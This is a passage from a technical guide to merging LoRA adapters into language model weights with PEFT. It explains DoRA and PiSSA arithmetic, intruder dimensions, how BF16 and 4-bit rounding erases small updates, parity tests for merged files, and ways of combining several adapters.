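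The other solution is to keep the updates identical during training, which is what `ensure_weight_tying=True` is for. The setting is off by default, can't tie layers that the base model keeps separate, and relies partly on the layers having the usual names. If an adapter changes either tied layer, comparing `merged_out` with `adapted_out` is especially worthwhile, because the comparison should reveal an update that has affected the wrong layer.

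PEFT's `layer_replication` setting can also change the number of layers, for example turning a five-layer model into a seven-layer one with the original layers in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4 and a separate adapter on each copy. An auditor then has to match each layer to its original instead of comparing layers with the same number.

### Variants that change the calculation

#### rsLoRA and settings for individual layers

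Setting `use_rslora=True` scales the update by alpha/√r instead of alpha/r. PEFT reads this setting from the configuration, and the rest of the merge is unchanged. However, a hand-written merge script that assumes alpha/r adds too small an update.

The scaling can also vary within one adapter, because `rank_pattern` and `alpha_pattern` set different values for different layers, matched by name. The pattern `foo` matches layers called foo anywhere in the model, while `^foo` matches only the one at the top level. Anyone calculating update sizes by hand has to apply the same matching rules.

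#### DoRA

DoRA (weight-decomposed low-rank adaptation) trains a LoRA adapter together with a list of magnitudes. PyTorch's torchtune documentation describes one magnitude per output channel, which means one per row of W when the layer is written as Wx. Descriptions that transpose W call these columns.

The magnitudes rescale the base weights as well as the update. In PyTorch's code, the layer divides each magnitude by the length of the corresponding row of W + sBA and multiplies the whole output by the result. NVIDIA's *bridge.peft.dora_layers* reference also describes the scaling as acting on the combined base and adapter outputs. If D is a diagonal matrix of these factors, the merged matrix and its difference from the base are:

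W′ = D(W + sBA)

W′ − W = (D − I)W + sDBA

Here I is the identity matrix. The second term has rank at most r, but the first is a rescaled copy of the base matrix and can have full rank. In the running example, W + sBA has the rows (6, 3) and (9, 6). If training produces factors of 2/3 and 1/3, the merged rows are (4, 2) and (3, 2). Subtracting the base rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) gives (2, 1) and (2, 0). Neither row is a multiple of the other, so the rank-1 adapter has produced a rank-2 difference. In a 4096 by 4096 matrix, a rank-16 DoRA adapter could produce a difference of rank 4096.

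An auditor who expects a low-rank difference could therefore mistake a DoRA merge for full fine-tuning. The low-rank part is still there, but the auditor has to estimate the row factors before finding it.

Hugging Face's *Weight-Decomposed Low-Rank Adaptation (DoRA)* page reports that an unmerged DoRA adapter on Llama 3.1 8B took 139% more time than plain LoRA. Caching reduced the extra time to 17% but used 41% more memory. Hugging Face recommends merging DoRA adapters, which avoids both the slowdown and the extra memory.

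#### PiSSA and OLoRA

Standard LoRA starts from an update of zero and leaves the base weights unchanged. PiSSA initialises A and B from the largest components of the base matrix's SVD and subtracts those components from the frozen weights. OLoRA does something similar with a QR factorisation. An adapter trained with either method therefore fits the altered base weights rather than the originals.

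The *LoRA* guide derives the conversion back to an ordinary update. It writes the product as AB where this notation has had BA, and leaves out the scaling. Let A₀B₀ be the starting product and W_res the part of the base that remains frozen:

W = W_res + A₀B₀

After training, the frozen part is the same but the product is now AB:

W + ΔW = W_res + AB

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives:

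ΔW = AB − A₀B₀

The example matrix W has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and its largest SVD part has 1.5 in every position. A rank-1 PiSSA adapter starts with that part as its product AB, which leaves W_res with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). If training changes AB to rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), the trained layer is W_res + AB, with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 4.5). Adding AB to the original W instead gives rows (3, 3) and (3, 6). Every entry is too large by 1.5 because this merge counts the starting product twice.

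The correct ΔW has the rows (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 2.5), which has rank 2. In general, subtracting one rank-r product from another gives a matrix of rank up to 2r. A rank-16 PiSSA adapter can therefore leave a rank-32 difference in the merged weights.

PEFT's `subtract_mutated_init` function does this conversion, but it needs the starting values as well as the trained ones. The same caution applies to CorDA and LoRA-GA, which also alter the base before training, but not to PEFT's `orthogonal` or MiCA options, which use special starting values without changing the base weights.

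#### Activated LoRA

With Activated LoRA, a layer uses W until a chosen sequence of tokens appears, and W + sBA from there on, so the base and adapted models can share the calculations for the earlier text. But no single matrix can act as W for some tokens and W + sBA for others, so merging is impossible, and PEFT raises an error if someone tries. PEFT doesn't support merging its Arrow router either, because the router mixes adapters differently for each token.

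#### Expert layers stored as parameters

In many mixture-of-experts models, Transformers stores the weights of all the experts in one three-dimensional tensor instead of in separate layers. PEFT applies LoRA to these tensors through `target_parameters` instead of the usual `target_modules`, and the merge functions work as before.

An auditor should compare each expert's slice of the block separately. The ranks can be very low, because the *LoRA* guide's recipe for such models divides the chosen rank by the number of experts, with a minimum of 1. A chosen rank of 16 becomes 2 with eight experts and 1 with 128. A comparison script that checks only ordinary linear layers would miss these changes.

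### What merging does to singular values and vectors

You generally can't find a merged matrix's singular values by adding those of the original matrix and the update. In the running example, W has singular values 3 and 1, and the update has one nonzero singular value, 10. The merged matrix has singular values of about 12.7 and 0.71. The larger is slightly below 3 + 10, and the smaller is below the original 1.

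Merging also changes the directions, which are called singular vectors. The strongest output direction is (1, 1) for W and (1, 2) for the update. For the merged matrix, it is about (1, 1.62), which lies between the two.

In a large model, even a small update can introduce some of the strongest directions in the merged matrix. In the GPT-3 example from Hu and colleagues, the base matrix's norm was spread over 12,288 directions, so its typical singular value was about 0.56. The rank-4 update had a much smaller norm, but it was spread over only four directions, so its typical singular value was about 3.5.

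### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that LoRA often adds strong directions, called intruder dimensions, that resemble nothing in the base matrix. They measure resemblance by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder dimension if its highest cosine similarity with any singular vector of the base matrix is below a threshold, ε.

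In a space with many dimensions, a vector can be unlike every base direction even when those directions together span the whole space. In two dimensions, any vector has a similarity of at least 0.71 with one of two perpendicular axes. In four dimensions, the vector (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has a similarity of only 0.5 with each axis, and in 4096 dimensions the highest similarity can be as low as 1/64.

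The search for intruders has four steps:

1. Calculate the SVD of the base matrix and of the fine-tuned or merged matrix.
2. Take the k strongest singular vectors of the fine-tuned matrix. The main experiments use k = 10.
3. Compare each one with every singular vector of the base matrix, ignoring the sign of the similarity, because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary.
4. Count those whose highest similarity is below ε, and add up the counts over all the matrices in the model.

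#### How LoRA differs from full fine-tuning

Shuttleworth and colleagues applied this to Llama 2 7B models fine-tuned on code or mathematics, an earlier Llama model fine-tuned on instructions, and RoBERTa-base, a small text-classification model, fine-tuned on six tasks. Fully fine-tuned models almost never had intruders among their ten strongest directions, even with ε between 0.6 and 0.9, while the LoRA models had many. Intruders appeared in Llama 2 at ranks up to at least 256, and also with four LoRA variants, including PiSSA and AdaLoRA.

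LoRA doesn't always produce intruders, however. A rank-2048 adapter for mathematics had none and looked much like full fine-tuning. With alpha fixed at 8, adapters of every rank had intruders, but setting alpha to twice the rank produced fewer. Intruders in a merged model are therefore some evidence of a low-rank update, but their absence doesn't rule out LoRA.

#### The link to forgetting

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at things it could do before, which researchers call forgetting. For RoBERTa, the study measured forgetting as the model's loss on a sample of its original training data. The researchers trained rank-8 adapters on one task at several learning rates and counted intruders during training. The rank correlation between the number of intruders and forgetting was 0.97 for RoBERTa and 0.59 for Llama 2. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the models by intruders and by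 forgetting gives the same order. The number of intruders was not significantly correlated with accuracy on the new task for either model.

The correlation alone doesn't show that intruders cause forgetting, since a high learning rate or longer training could increase both. The researchers therefore multiplied the strongest intruder's contribution in each matrix by a number λ, where 1 leaves it unchanged and 0 removes it. In a rank-256 Llama 2 adapter for mathematics, λ = 0.3 removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. In a RoBERTa example, λ = 0.7 also removed a third of the forgetting, with no loss of accuracy.

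For comparison, shrinking neighbouring directions that came from the base model increased forgetting. That control is fairly weak, because shrinking something the model learned in its original training is likely to hurt it anyway. The direct intervention is still good evidence that the new directions contribute to forgetting, and that the new task often doesn't need them at full strength.

LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning in most of the single-task comparisons. Only LoRA models with high learning rates and many intruder dimensions forgot more.

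The result reversed when the researchers merged repeatedly. They trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging the adapter after each task and starting a new one for the next. Each merge added more intruder dimensions. At every rank, the LoRA models lost performance on earlier tasks faster than the fully fine-tuned model, and the lowest ranks, which had the most intruder dimensions, did worst. Shuttleworth and colleagues take this as a reason to keep adapters separate rather than combine them. The experiment used one small model, but it is a good reason to retest earlier tasks after each merge in a series.

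#### Reducing intruders with PEFT

PEFT has since added a version of this remedy. It works on an adapter that is still attached, so it has to run before the merge:

```python
from peft.tuners.lora.intruders import reduce_intruder_dimension

reduce_intruder_dimension(model, mitigation_lambda=0.75)
merged = model.merge_and_unload()
```

The function keeps the original adapter and activates a modified one called `intruder_reduced`, which the merge then uses. By default, it examines the ten strongest directions and uses a threshold of 0.5.

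The strength setting is easy to misread because PEFT's documentation defines `mitigation_lambda` as the share of the intruder that the function subtracts, while λ in the paper is the share that remains. PEFT's default of 0.75 therefore corresponds to λ = 0.25 in the paper. This is a much stronger reduction than at λ = 0.7 and 0.9, where Shuttleworth and colleagues found almost no effect on the new task.

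Subtracting more of the intruder preserves more of the base model's knowledge but removes more of what the adapter learned. Hugging Face does not promise that the defaults will suit a particular adapter, and advises having a benchmark ready to measure the effect. A sensible test covers the adapter's task and some unrelated ones. The modified adapter also changes the base weights differently than the original would, so an auditor who later compares the merged model with the published adapter shouldn't expect an exact match.

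## Why the merged model can differ from the one that was trained

A merged model can differ from the adapted one only because its file can't store exact numbers. Merging rounds each entry of W + sBA to one of a limited set of values, normally the nearest. If the update is small compared with the gaps between those values, much of it is lost, usually without an error message.

### How rounding erases a small update

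Computers store most weights in floating-point formats, which work like scientific notation. With three significant digits, you can write 7.50 or 7.51 but nothing in between. You can also write 750 or 751, so the gap between neighbouring numbers, or rounding step, grows with the size of the number. BF16, a common format for language models, keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 0.5 and 1, its rounding step is 1/256, or about 0.0039.

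The next BF16 number above a weight of 0.75 is about 0.7539. An update of 0.001 gives 0.751, which is closer to 0.75, so the saved weight doesn't change. An update of 0.003 gives 0.753, which is closer to 0.7539, so the saved weight changes by 0.0039, about 30% more than the trained update. The cutoff between rounding down and rounding up is half the gap between the two BF16 numbers, or about 0.00195.

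Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, gives the general rule for which updates rounding erases. The representable values nearest a weight w are between |w|/256 and |w|/128 away, so rounding erases every update smaller than |w|/512 (about 0.2% of the weight) and some updates up to |w|/256 (about 0.4%). For example, an update of 0.00001 can't change any weight larger than about 0.004.

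Singh studies robot-control models whose training writes each small update directly to BF16 weights, where rounding can erase it. LoRA largely avoids this problem during training because A and B are separate matrices with small entries, and small changes can build up in them. The accumulated change is rounded against W only once, at the merge, so training can appear to go well until then. Doing the addition at higher precision doesn't help if the result is still saved in BF16.

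Other formats have very different steps. For a weight of 0.75:

| Storage format | Gap to the nearest other value | Change needed to move the weight |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.00000006 | 0.00000003 |
| BF16 | 0.0039 | 0.00195 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 0.0625 | 0.031 |
| NVFP4 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The FP8 row assumes a scale of 1. NVFP4 stores each weight as a four-bit number with a magnitude of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. It multiplies this number by a scale shared by 16 neighbouring weights and by another scale shared by the whole matrix. If the two scales multiply to 0.125, the three largest values a weight can take are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.375.

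### How much of an update survives

Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, measured the loss on Nemotron-3.5, an NVIDIA model with 120 billion weights. They define the retained fraction as

κ = ‖W′ − W‖ / ‖sBA‖

where W′ is the saved matrix after rounding, and both Frobenius norms cover all the adapted matrices together. In BF16, the update had a norm of 0.1231 and the saved change had a norm of 0.0419, so κ was 34%. When they merged the same adapter into NVIDIA's compressed release of the model, which mixes FP8 and NVFP4, κ was 7%. The FP8 matrices kept 8% to 12% of the update's norm. The NVFP4 matrices kept nothing, because not one four-bit code changed.

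In BF16, only 2.6% of the adapted weights changed. They account for a third of the norm because their updates were the largest relative to the rounding step, and rounding changed each of them by a full step.

The retained fraction therefore doesn't measure the share of changes that were saved correctly. Suppose four weights are all 0.75 and their updates are 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.003. The first three updates vanish and the last becomes 0.0039. The norm is 0.0035 for the full update and 0.0039 for the saved change, so κ is 113% even though three of the four changes were lost.

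Sandha and colleagues compared the direction of the saved change with that of the trained update by treating each as a vector and calculating their cosine similarity. It was about 0.26 in BF16 and 0.11 to 0.14 for the FP8 matrices. Two unrelated changes to billions of weights would score close to 0, so the saved change still carries some of what the adapter learned. But it is far from a scaled-down copy of the update, which makes it harder to match a merged model to a particular adapter. Whether a weight changes depends on its size and the size of its update, not on how much the weight matters to the task.

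Merging preserves a greater share of larger updates. It kept 7% of the update's norm at training step 5, 34% at step 100 (the version that Sandha and colleagues released), and 38% at the end of training.

You can estimate these quantities for one matrix before merging anything:

```python
def rounding_loss(W, delta):      # W: base weights in BF16; delta: sBA in FP32
    saved = (W.float() + delta).to(torch.bfloat16)
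    change = saved.float() - W.float()
    retained = change.norm() / delta.norm()
    moved = (change != 0).float().mean()
    cosine = (change * delta).sum() / (change.norm() * delta.norm())
    return retained, moved, cosine
```

If no weight moves, the cosine comes out as NaN.

### Training on the rounded weights

One remedy is to let training see the rounding. Ordinary LoRA training computes the loss with W + sBA and rounds only when someone saves the merged model. In merge-aware training, as Sandha and colleagues call their method, each training step does the following:

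1. It adds sBA to W and rounds the sum to the storage format, keeping the scales that NVIDIA shipped.
2. It runs the model on the rounded weights and computes the loss.
3. It updates A and B in FP32, using the gradient they would have if the rounding had not happened.

A tiny change to A or B usually leaves every rounded weight unchanged, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. Training therefore uses a straight-through estimator, which ignores the rounding when computing the gradient. A and B can then accumulate small changes until some weight crosses the midpoint between two rounded values, and the loss reflects the new value.

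For comparison, the researchers trained a plain LoRA adapter on the same data with the same learning rate and merged it at the same step. By the weight measures, the two merged models were almost identical. Both kept 34% of the norm, with a cosine of 0.26. Their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) and SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) were not:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-bench Verified |
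|---|---|---|
| Base, NVIDIA's figures | 60.7 | 71.1 |
| Base, researchers' own runs | 63.3 | not run |
| Plain LoRA, merged | 63.5 | 70.5 |
| Merge-aware | 69.1 | 72.3 |

The headline gain of 8.4 points on Terminal-Bench is measured against NVIDIA's score for the base model. The gain is 5.8 points when measured against the researchers' own runs of the base model, and the plain adapter gains almost nothing by that comparison.

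However, the experiment doesn't isolate the loss caused by merging. It includes no score for the plain adapter before merging, so that adapter may never have improved the model much. The merge-aware run also imitated the serving software's FP8 attention arithmetic, while the plain run did not. The researchers chose step 100 partly because it scored best on 67 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, which favours the released model on that benchmark.

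Merge-aware training makes the surviving part of the update useful, but it doesn't preserve more of the update and can't do much where nothing survives. For the compressed release, the team quadrupled the learning rate on the FP8 matrices and kept the four-bit ones frozen, because updates to those would have had to be about a hundred times larger to change any codes. Scores on five coding benchmarks rose by 0.7 to 3.0 points.

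### Does the loss show in the outputs?

The merged model often differs from the one that was trained, though not always in its average scores. The broadest check is in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), in which Gupta, Zhang and Jin trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to resist misleading hints in multiple-choice questions. They had been merging their adapters into BF16 weights with `merge_and_unload` and decided to test whether that was safe. Before looking at any results, they decided that a merged result would stand only if the merged and unmerged models gave the same answer on at least 99% of 3,406 test prompts and each of three main rates differed by no more than 0.02.

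Only 3 of 51 checkpoints passed. Agreement ranged from 92.4% to 99.1%, so in the worst case merging changed about 260 answers. Most average rates barely changed, presumably because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. The clearest exception was a reinforcement-learning method, whose effect was weakened by merging. On Gemma, the merged version followed unfamiliar kinds of misleading hints 5.9 percentage points more often than the unmerged one. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the method's update was small and spread thinly over many weights. They re-ran nearly all their experiments with unmerged adapters.

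Image and video generators may be more sensitive to rounding, because they run the same network repeatedly and each pass builds on the last. In *Sol-H3*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested an adapter that lets MiniMax-H3, a video model with 33 billion weights, generate a clip in eight passes. In the six matrices they inspected, 86% to 94% of the nonzero updates were lost in the merge because the result rounded back to the original weight.

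They then did the layers' arithmetic in FP32 and compared the model's first-pass prediction with that of the ordinary unmerged model. The typical error relative to that reference was 35.26% with merged weights stored in BF16 and 6.24% with merged weights stored in FP32. An unmerged adapter with FP32 arithmetic differed by 6.08%, so most of the 6.24% comes from the change in arithmetic and hardly any from merging. The much larger error with BF16 comes mainly from storing the merged weights in that format.

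These figures come from one input and one pass, and a numerical difference doesn't measure quality. But in a full test clip, merging changed a dinosaur's appearance, a girl's hairstyle and the timing of the action, and added grid-like colour patterns. Keeping the adapter separate took 6% longer than merging. A version that combined some of the extra operations took 3% longer and matched the ordinary unmerged output byte for byte on the inputs tested.

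### Merging into an 8-bit or 4-bit base

People often train adapters on a quantised base, meaning one whose weights they have compressed to 8 or 4 bits, because it needs much less memory. In QLoRA, the best-known version of this, the adapter stays at 16 bits beside a 4-bit base, so nothing rounds the update during training. Merging into such a base takes three operations:

W′ = requantise(dequantise(W) + sBA)

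Dequantising multiplies the stored codes by their scales to get ordinary numbers. The merge adds the update to these numbers, and requantising finds new codes and scales for the sum.

An 8-bit integer format spaces its values evenly. If the largest weight in a row is 1.27 and the codes run from −127 to 127, adjacent values are 0.01 apart throughout the row, and an update below 0.005 has no effect unless the scale also changes. At 4 bits, the gaps are far larger.

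Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-QLoRA*, measured the effect on four models that already had 4-bit weights. Besides NVFP4, they used MXFP4, a similar format in which 32 weights share a scale that must be a power of two. The table shows accuracy on Banking77, a test of sorting customers' questions to a bank into 77 categories, with simple rounding at the merge:

| Model and format | Base | Adapter unmerged | Adapter merged |
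|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, NVFP4 | 49.2% | 93.0% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3 30B, NVFP4 | 69.6% | 92.8% | 69.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B, MXFP4 | 73.9% | 91.7% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MXFP4 | 60.6% | 96.0% | 94.0% |

The merge erased about 85% of the adapter's gain on Llama and returned Qwen to its base accuracy. The two MXFP4 models lost little on this task and at most 3.6 points on three others. These results don't show that MXFP4 is safer, because the MXFP4 models were also much larger and came from different families. A further experiment that separated the effects of block size and scale precision did not support the format as the explanation.

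The NVFP4 result has a more systematic cause than noise drowning out a small signal. The base weights already sit exactly on values that the format can represent, so if the update is smaller than half a step, the closest representable matrix to W + sBA is W itself. Li, Wang and colleagues checked 140,000 blocks of weights and found that the original block was the best possible approximation in 99.4% of them. Searching harder for the closest match therefore doesn't help, and two more careful rounding methods did as badly as simple rounding on Llama.

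GPTQ, which uses sample inputs to adjust later weights for the rounding errors in earlier ones, did much better. In one Llama run, the model merged with GPTQ scored 91.5%, compared with 94.0% unmerged. Merge-aware LoRA training lost at most 0.2 points on any of the 16 combinations of model and task. The paper's own method keeps the four-bit codes fixed and trains only the scales, rounding them during training, so merging copies the trained values exactly. This method was about as accurate as merge-aware LoRA.

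### Quantised base or full-precision original

An adapter trained on a quantised base can be merged into three different sets of weights. Suppose the original BF16 weight is 0.531, the 4-bit base stores it as 0.5, and the adapter adds 0.01. During training, the layer behaved as if the weight were 0.51.

| Merge target | Saved weight |
|---|---|
| 4-bit base, requantised | 0.5 |
| 4-bit base, expanded to BF16 and left there | 0.512 |
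| Full-precision original, in BF16 | 0.543 |

Merging the adapter into the 4-bit base loses the update. Merging it into the base expanded from 4-bit to higher precision comes closest to the trained model. Merging it into the original base restores the 0.031 that quantisation removed and produces an untested model. The result may be better than the trained model, but the adapter never trained with the original weights and may have learned to compensate for the difference.

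Hugging Face's *Quantization* guide for PEFT rules out some merge targets but doesn't recommend any one of the others. PEFT can't merge into AQLM weights, and doesn't yet support merging for models quantised with Intel Neural Compressor or for NVIDIA's Transformer Engine layers. With the torchao library, merging works correctly only for LoRA with 8-bit integer weights. Other combinations will probably raise an error, and the guide warns that if they don't, the results will still be wrong. When PEFT merges into a 4-bit layer from the bitsandbytes library, it warns that rounding may change the model's outputs.

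The forum thread *Do I need to dequantization before merging the qlora* quotes more direct advice from the documentation of Hugging Face's DPO trainer, a tool for training on human preferences. For QLoRA adapters, the documentation calls dequantising the base before merging "the best option". The arithmetic supports this if the aim is to reproduce the trained model. The Banking77 results are also a strong reason not to round a small update straight back into NVFP4. They don't show whether the dequantised base or the original gives better answers, because the main experiments in *Scale-QLoRA* don't include a merge into the original. Anyone with access to both bases can merge the adapter into each and test the results.

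Either BF16 merge produces a file about four times as large as a 4-bit one, so the memory saving is gone. Compressing the merged model again for serving can bring the loss back. Sandha and colleagues cite earlier work in which 4-bit quantisation undid small updates meant to remove knowledge from a model.

### When rounding matters little

Rounding to BF16 changes each weight by at most about 0.4% of its size, so the norm of the rounding error across a matrix is at most about 0.4% of the matrix's norm. In Hu and colleagues' GPT-3 example, the norm of the update is 11% of the base matrix's norm, so the BF16 rounding error would be at most about 4% of the update.

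The Nemotron update was only 0.009% as large as its base matrices, over a thousand times smaller in relative terms. Sandha and colleagues deliberately kept it small by using a peak learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁷, whereas the LoRA recipes that Singh surveyed use 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴. Most people should therefore not expect a retained fraction of 34% from an ordinary adapter in BF16.

Merged and unmerged models can give different answers even when training used a higher learning rate. One of Gupta and colleagues' methods used 10⁻⁴ on Gemma, and its merged and unmerged models still disagreed on 2% to 3% of prompts. These differences may be harmless in a chatbot's wording, but not in a study of whether training changed particular answers.

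Saving the merged model in FP32 makes the rounding error negligible, but the file is twice as large as in BF16. Loading that file in BF16 still rounds the weights. The merge script in the previous section uses FP32 throughout, so its comparison can't detect this later rounding.

### A parity test for the merged file

A parity test checks whether the merged model behaves like the unmerged one. The merge script compares the base, adapted and merged models on one prompt, and the parity test extends this comparison to many. The tester should reload the merged model from its saved file, using the same number format and software that will be used to serve it.

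Internal activations are a poor basis for a pass mark. In the forum thread *Model merging leads to different output*, a user found that only about 10% of a model's final activations were identical after a BF16 merge, and a reply called some loss of precision inevitable. Neither fact tells the user whether the model's answers have changed. More useful comparisons are:

- the scores for the next token, which reveal small shifts before they change an answer
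- complete answers, with the model always choosing the most likely token so that random sampling doesn't add differences
- results on the adapter's own task and on some unrelated tasks

Overall agreement can be misleading if the adapter changes few answers. Suppose it changes 5 answers out of 1,000. A merge that erases the adapter completely would still agree with the unmerged model on 99.5% of prompts and pass a 99% rule. The tester should therefore also report agreement on just the prompts where the base and adapted models differ, which in this example would be zero. For benchmark scores, the equivalent is the share of the gain that survives:

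(merged − base) / (unmerged − base)

For Llama on Banking77, that is (55.6 − 49.2) / (93.0 − 49.2), or about 15%.

Testers need to write down the thresholds before anyone sees the merged results, since it is easy to find a reason to accept a difference afterwards. Gupta and colleagues' rule is a good starting point. It requires at least 99% agreement and allows no main rate to differ by more than 0.02. A tester could also require that a minimum share of the gain, such as 95%, survive the merge. Running the unmerged model twice first is useful for seeing how much the results vary without a merge. When Li, Wang and colleagues repeated one evaluation with the same code and adapter, they reproduced the accuracy only to within about 0.3 points. They always took the merged and unmerged scores from the same software, so that a difference between two serving programs couldn't be mistaken for a merging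 loss.

The unmerged model used as a reference can also be wrong. On a smaller Nemotron model, Sandha and colleagues found that keeping the adapter separate in BF16 applied it at only 0.4 to 0.5 times its full strength, because the software rounded the base output before adding the adapter's output. With an earlier adapter for the 120-billion-weight model, the serving software skipped 80 of the 232 adapted matrices without raising an error. If the unmerged model doesn't reproduce the results seen in training, the tester has to fix the problem before using that model to judge the merge.

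The merged file needs its own tests even if the unmerged adapter scored well, because the file contains different weights and is what users will run. Someone who has the base and the adapter can also check the file by recalculating the rounded sum for every adapted weight. Sandha and colleagues did this for all 5.09 billion adapted weights in their BF16 release and found no mismatches. The plain LoRA merge could have passed the same check because it was also rounded correctly, yet it scored no better than the base on Terminal-Bench.

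## Combining several adapters into one

To put several adapters for the same base model into one merged checkpoint, a user can merge them into the base weights one after another, which adds up their updates. Alternatively, the user can combine them into a new adapter with PEFT's `add_weighted_adapter` function and merge that. The function has eleven ways of combining adapters, and only one always gives the exact sum.

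### Merging in turn or building a new adapter

After two merges in turn, each weight matrix is

W + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂

In exact arithmetic, the order in which you merge two adapters makes no difference, and both apply at full strength. But in BF16, each merge rounds the result. Suppose a weight is 0.75 and each adapter adds 0.001. Two separate merges lose both updates, because each is less than half a rounding step. If you add the updates together before merging, their sum of 0.002 is just enough to move the weight to 0.7539.

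Building a new adapter takes an extra call and lets you choose a coefficient for each adapter:

```python
model = PeftModel.from_pretrained(base, "path/to/first", adapter_name="one")
model.load_adapter("path/to/second", adapter_name="two")
model.add_weighted_adapter(
    adapters=["one", "two"],
    weights=[0.7, 0.3],
    adapter_name="both",
    combination_type="cat",
)
model.set_adapter("both")
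merged = model.merge_and_unload(safe_merge=True)
```

The base weights don't change until the last line, so you can test the combination, or save it as an adapter, before merging it. The call to `set_adapter` is easy to forget, and without it `merge_and_unload()` merges whichever adapter was active before, here only `one`.

ParagEkbote (2024), in *Integration of merge-kit into PEFT*, asked for more merging methods, and a PEFT maintainer replied with the October 2024 source code of `add_weighted_adapter`. In that version, if an adapter with the requested name (such as `both`) already exists, the function returns without changing it or raising an error. Someone who changes the coefficients and runs the call again under the same name therefore keeps the old combination.

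The combination types differ in what they require and what they return:

| Combination type | Must ranks match? | Rank of the new adapter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cat` | no | sum of the ranks | exact sum |
| `linear` | yes | the shared rank | sum plus cross terms |
| `svd` (default) | no | the largest input rank, unless you set `svd_rank` | truncated sum |
| `magnitude_prune`, `ties` | yes | the shared rank | pruned, with cross terms |
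| `dare_linear`, `dare_ties` | yes | the shared rank | random, with cross terms |
| `magnitude_prune_svd`, `ties_svd` | no | as for `svd` | pruned, then truncated |
| `dare_linear_svd`, `dare_ties_svd` | no | as for `svd` | random, then truncated |

In PEFT's tests from 2024, `cat` combines a rank 8 adapter and a rank 20 adapter into a rank 28 adapter, and `svd` combines them into a rank 20 adapter. `linear` raises an error for the same pair.

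For example, if adapter 1 has the column B = (1, 0) and the row A = (1, 0), its update has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). Adapter 2 has (0, 1) for both, so its update has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). With all scalings and coefficients equal to 1, the updates sum to the identity matrix, which returns any input unchanged. For the input (3, 5), adapter 1 contributes (3, 0) and adapter 2 contributes (0, 5), which add up to (3, 5).

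### Concatenation

`cat` places the adapters side by side. In the formulas, w is the coefficient that the user chooses for an adapter, and c = ws is that coefficient times the adapter's scaling. For two adapters, the new B has the columns of B₁ followed by those of B₂, and the new A has the rows of c₁A₁ followed by those of c₂A₂. Their product is

BA = c₁B₁A₁ + c₂B₂A₂

Each B multiplies only its own A, so the result equals the weighted sum of the adapters' updates, apart from rounding error. In the example, the new B and the new A are both the identity matrix, and so is their product.

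The 2024 code applies all of c to A and leaves B unchanged. It then sets the new adapter's alpha equal to its rank, so the new scaling is 1 and c isn't applied twice. But it copies the other settings from the first adapter in the list, apparently including `use_rslora`. With that setting on, the new scaling would be √r instead of 1, which would make a rank-32 combination about 5.7 times too large. Anyone who combines rsLoRA adapters should check the size of the result.

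The drawback of `cat` is the size of the new adapter. Four rank-16 adapters make one of rank 64, and Hugging Face's *LoRA* guide warns that a large combination can cause out-of-memory errors. The size matters much less if the combined adapter will be merged into the base model than if it will be kept as a separate file, because the merged matrix has the same shape whatever the adapter's rank.

### Adding A and B separately

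`linear` keeps the rank down by adding the Bs to each other and the As to each other. Each adapter's B and A both get the square root of c, so that the two roots multiply back to c:

B = √c₁B₁ + √c₂B₂

A = √c₁A₁ + √c₂A₂

Multiplying these out gives four terms:

BA = c₁B₁A₁ + c₂B₂A₂ + √(c₁c₂)(B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

The last two products are cross terms. Each combines one adapter's B with the other's A, a pairing that never occurred in training. In the example, the new B and the new A are both (1, 1), so their product is a 2×2 matrix of ones. The ones on the diagonal are the two updates, and the other two are cross terms. The input (3, 5) now gives (8, 8) instead of (3, 5).

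The share of cross terms grows with the number of adapters. Two adapters produce two proper terms and two cross terms, while five produce five proper terms and twenty cross terms. If the adapters are unrelated and about equally large, the combined cross terms are about as large as the intended update for two adapters and about twice as large for five.

Related adapters cause a different problem. If two copies of the same adapter are combined with coefficients of 0.5 each, the weighted sum is the original adapter, but `linear` returns an update twice as large because the cross terms point in the same direction as the proper ones. The *LoRA* guide's example uses `linear` with coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3, which would give 1.92 times the original update if the adapters were identical.

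The cross terms also depend on how each file divides its update between B and A. If adapter 1 stores B as (2, 0) and A as (0.5, 0), its update stays the same, but the rows of the combined matrix become (1, 2) and (0.5, 1).

*LoRA Merging with SVD*, a 2025 ICML workshop paper, compares adding A and B separately, which it calls "direct merging", with adding the products, which it calls "multiplied merging". It finds that the cross terms in direct merging degrade performance and that multiplied merging does better. It also finds that multiplied merging has linear mode connectivity, meaning the loss stays low along the straight line between the models being merged. The paper then uses an SVD to turn the summed products back into two small matrices, and reports that this keeps the performance of multiplied merging and the memory savings of direct merging.

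#### Negative coefficients

A negative coefficient subtracts an adapter's effect. The 2024 code couldn't do this with `linear`, because it took the square root of the coefficient. According to the release notes mirrored on SourceForge (2025), PEFT 0.18.0 added support for negative coefficients, but the notes don't describe how the new code handles the sign.

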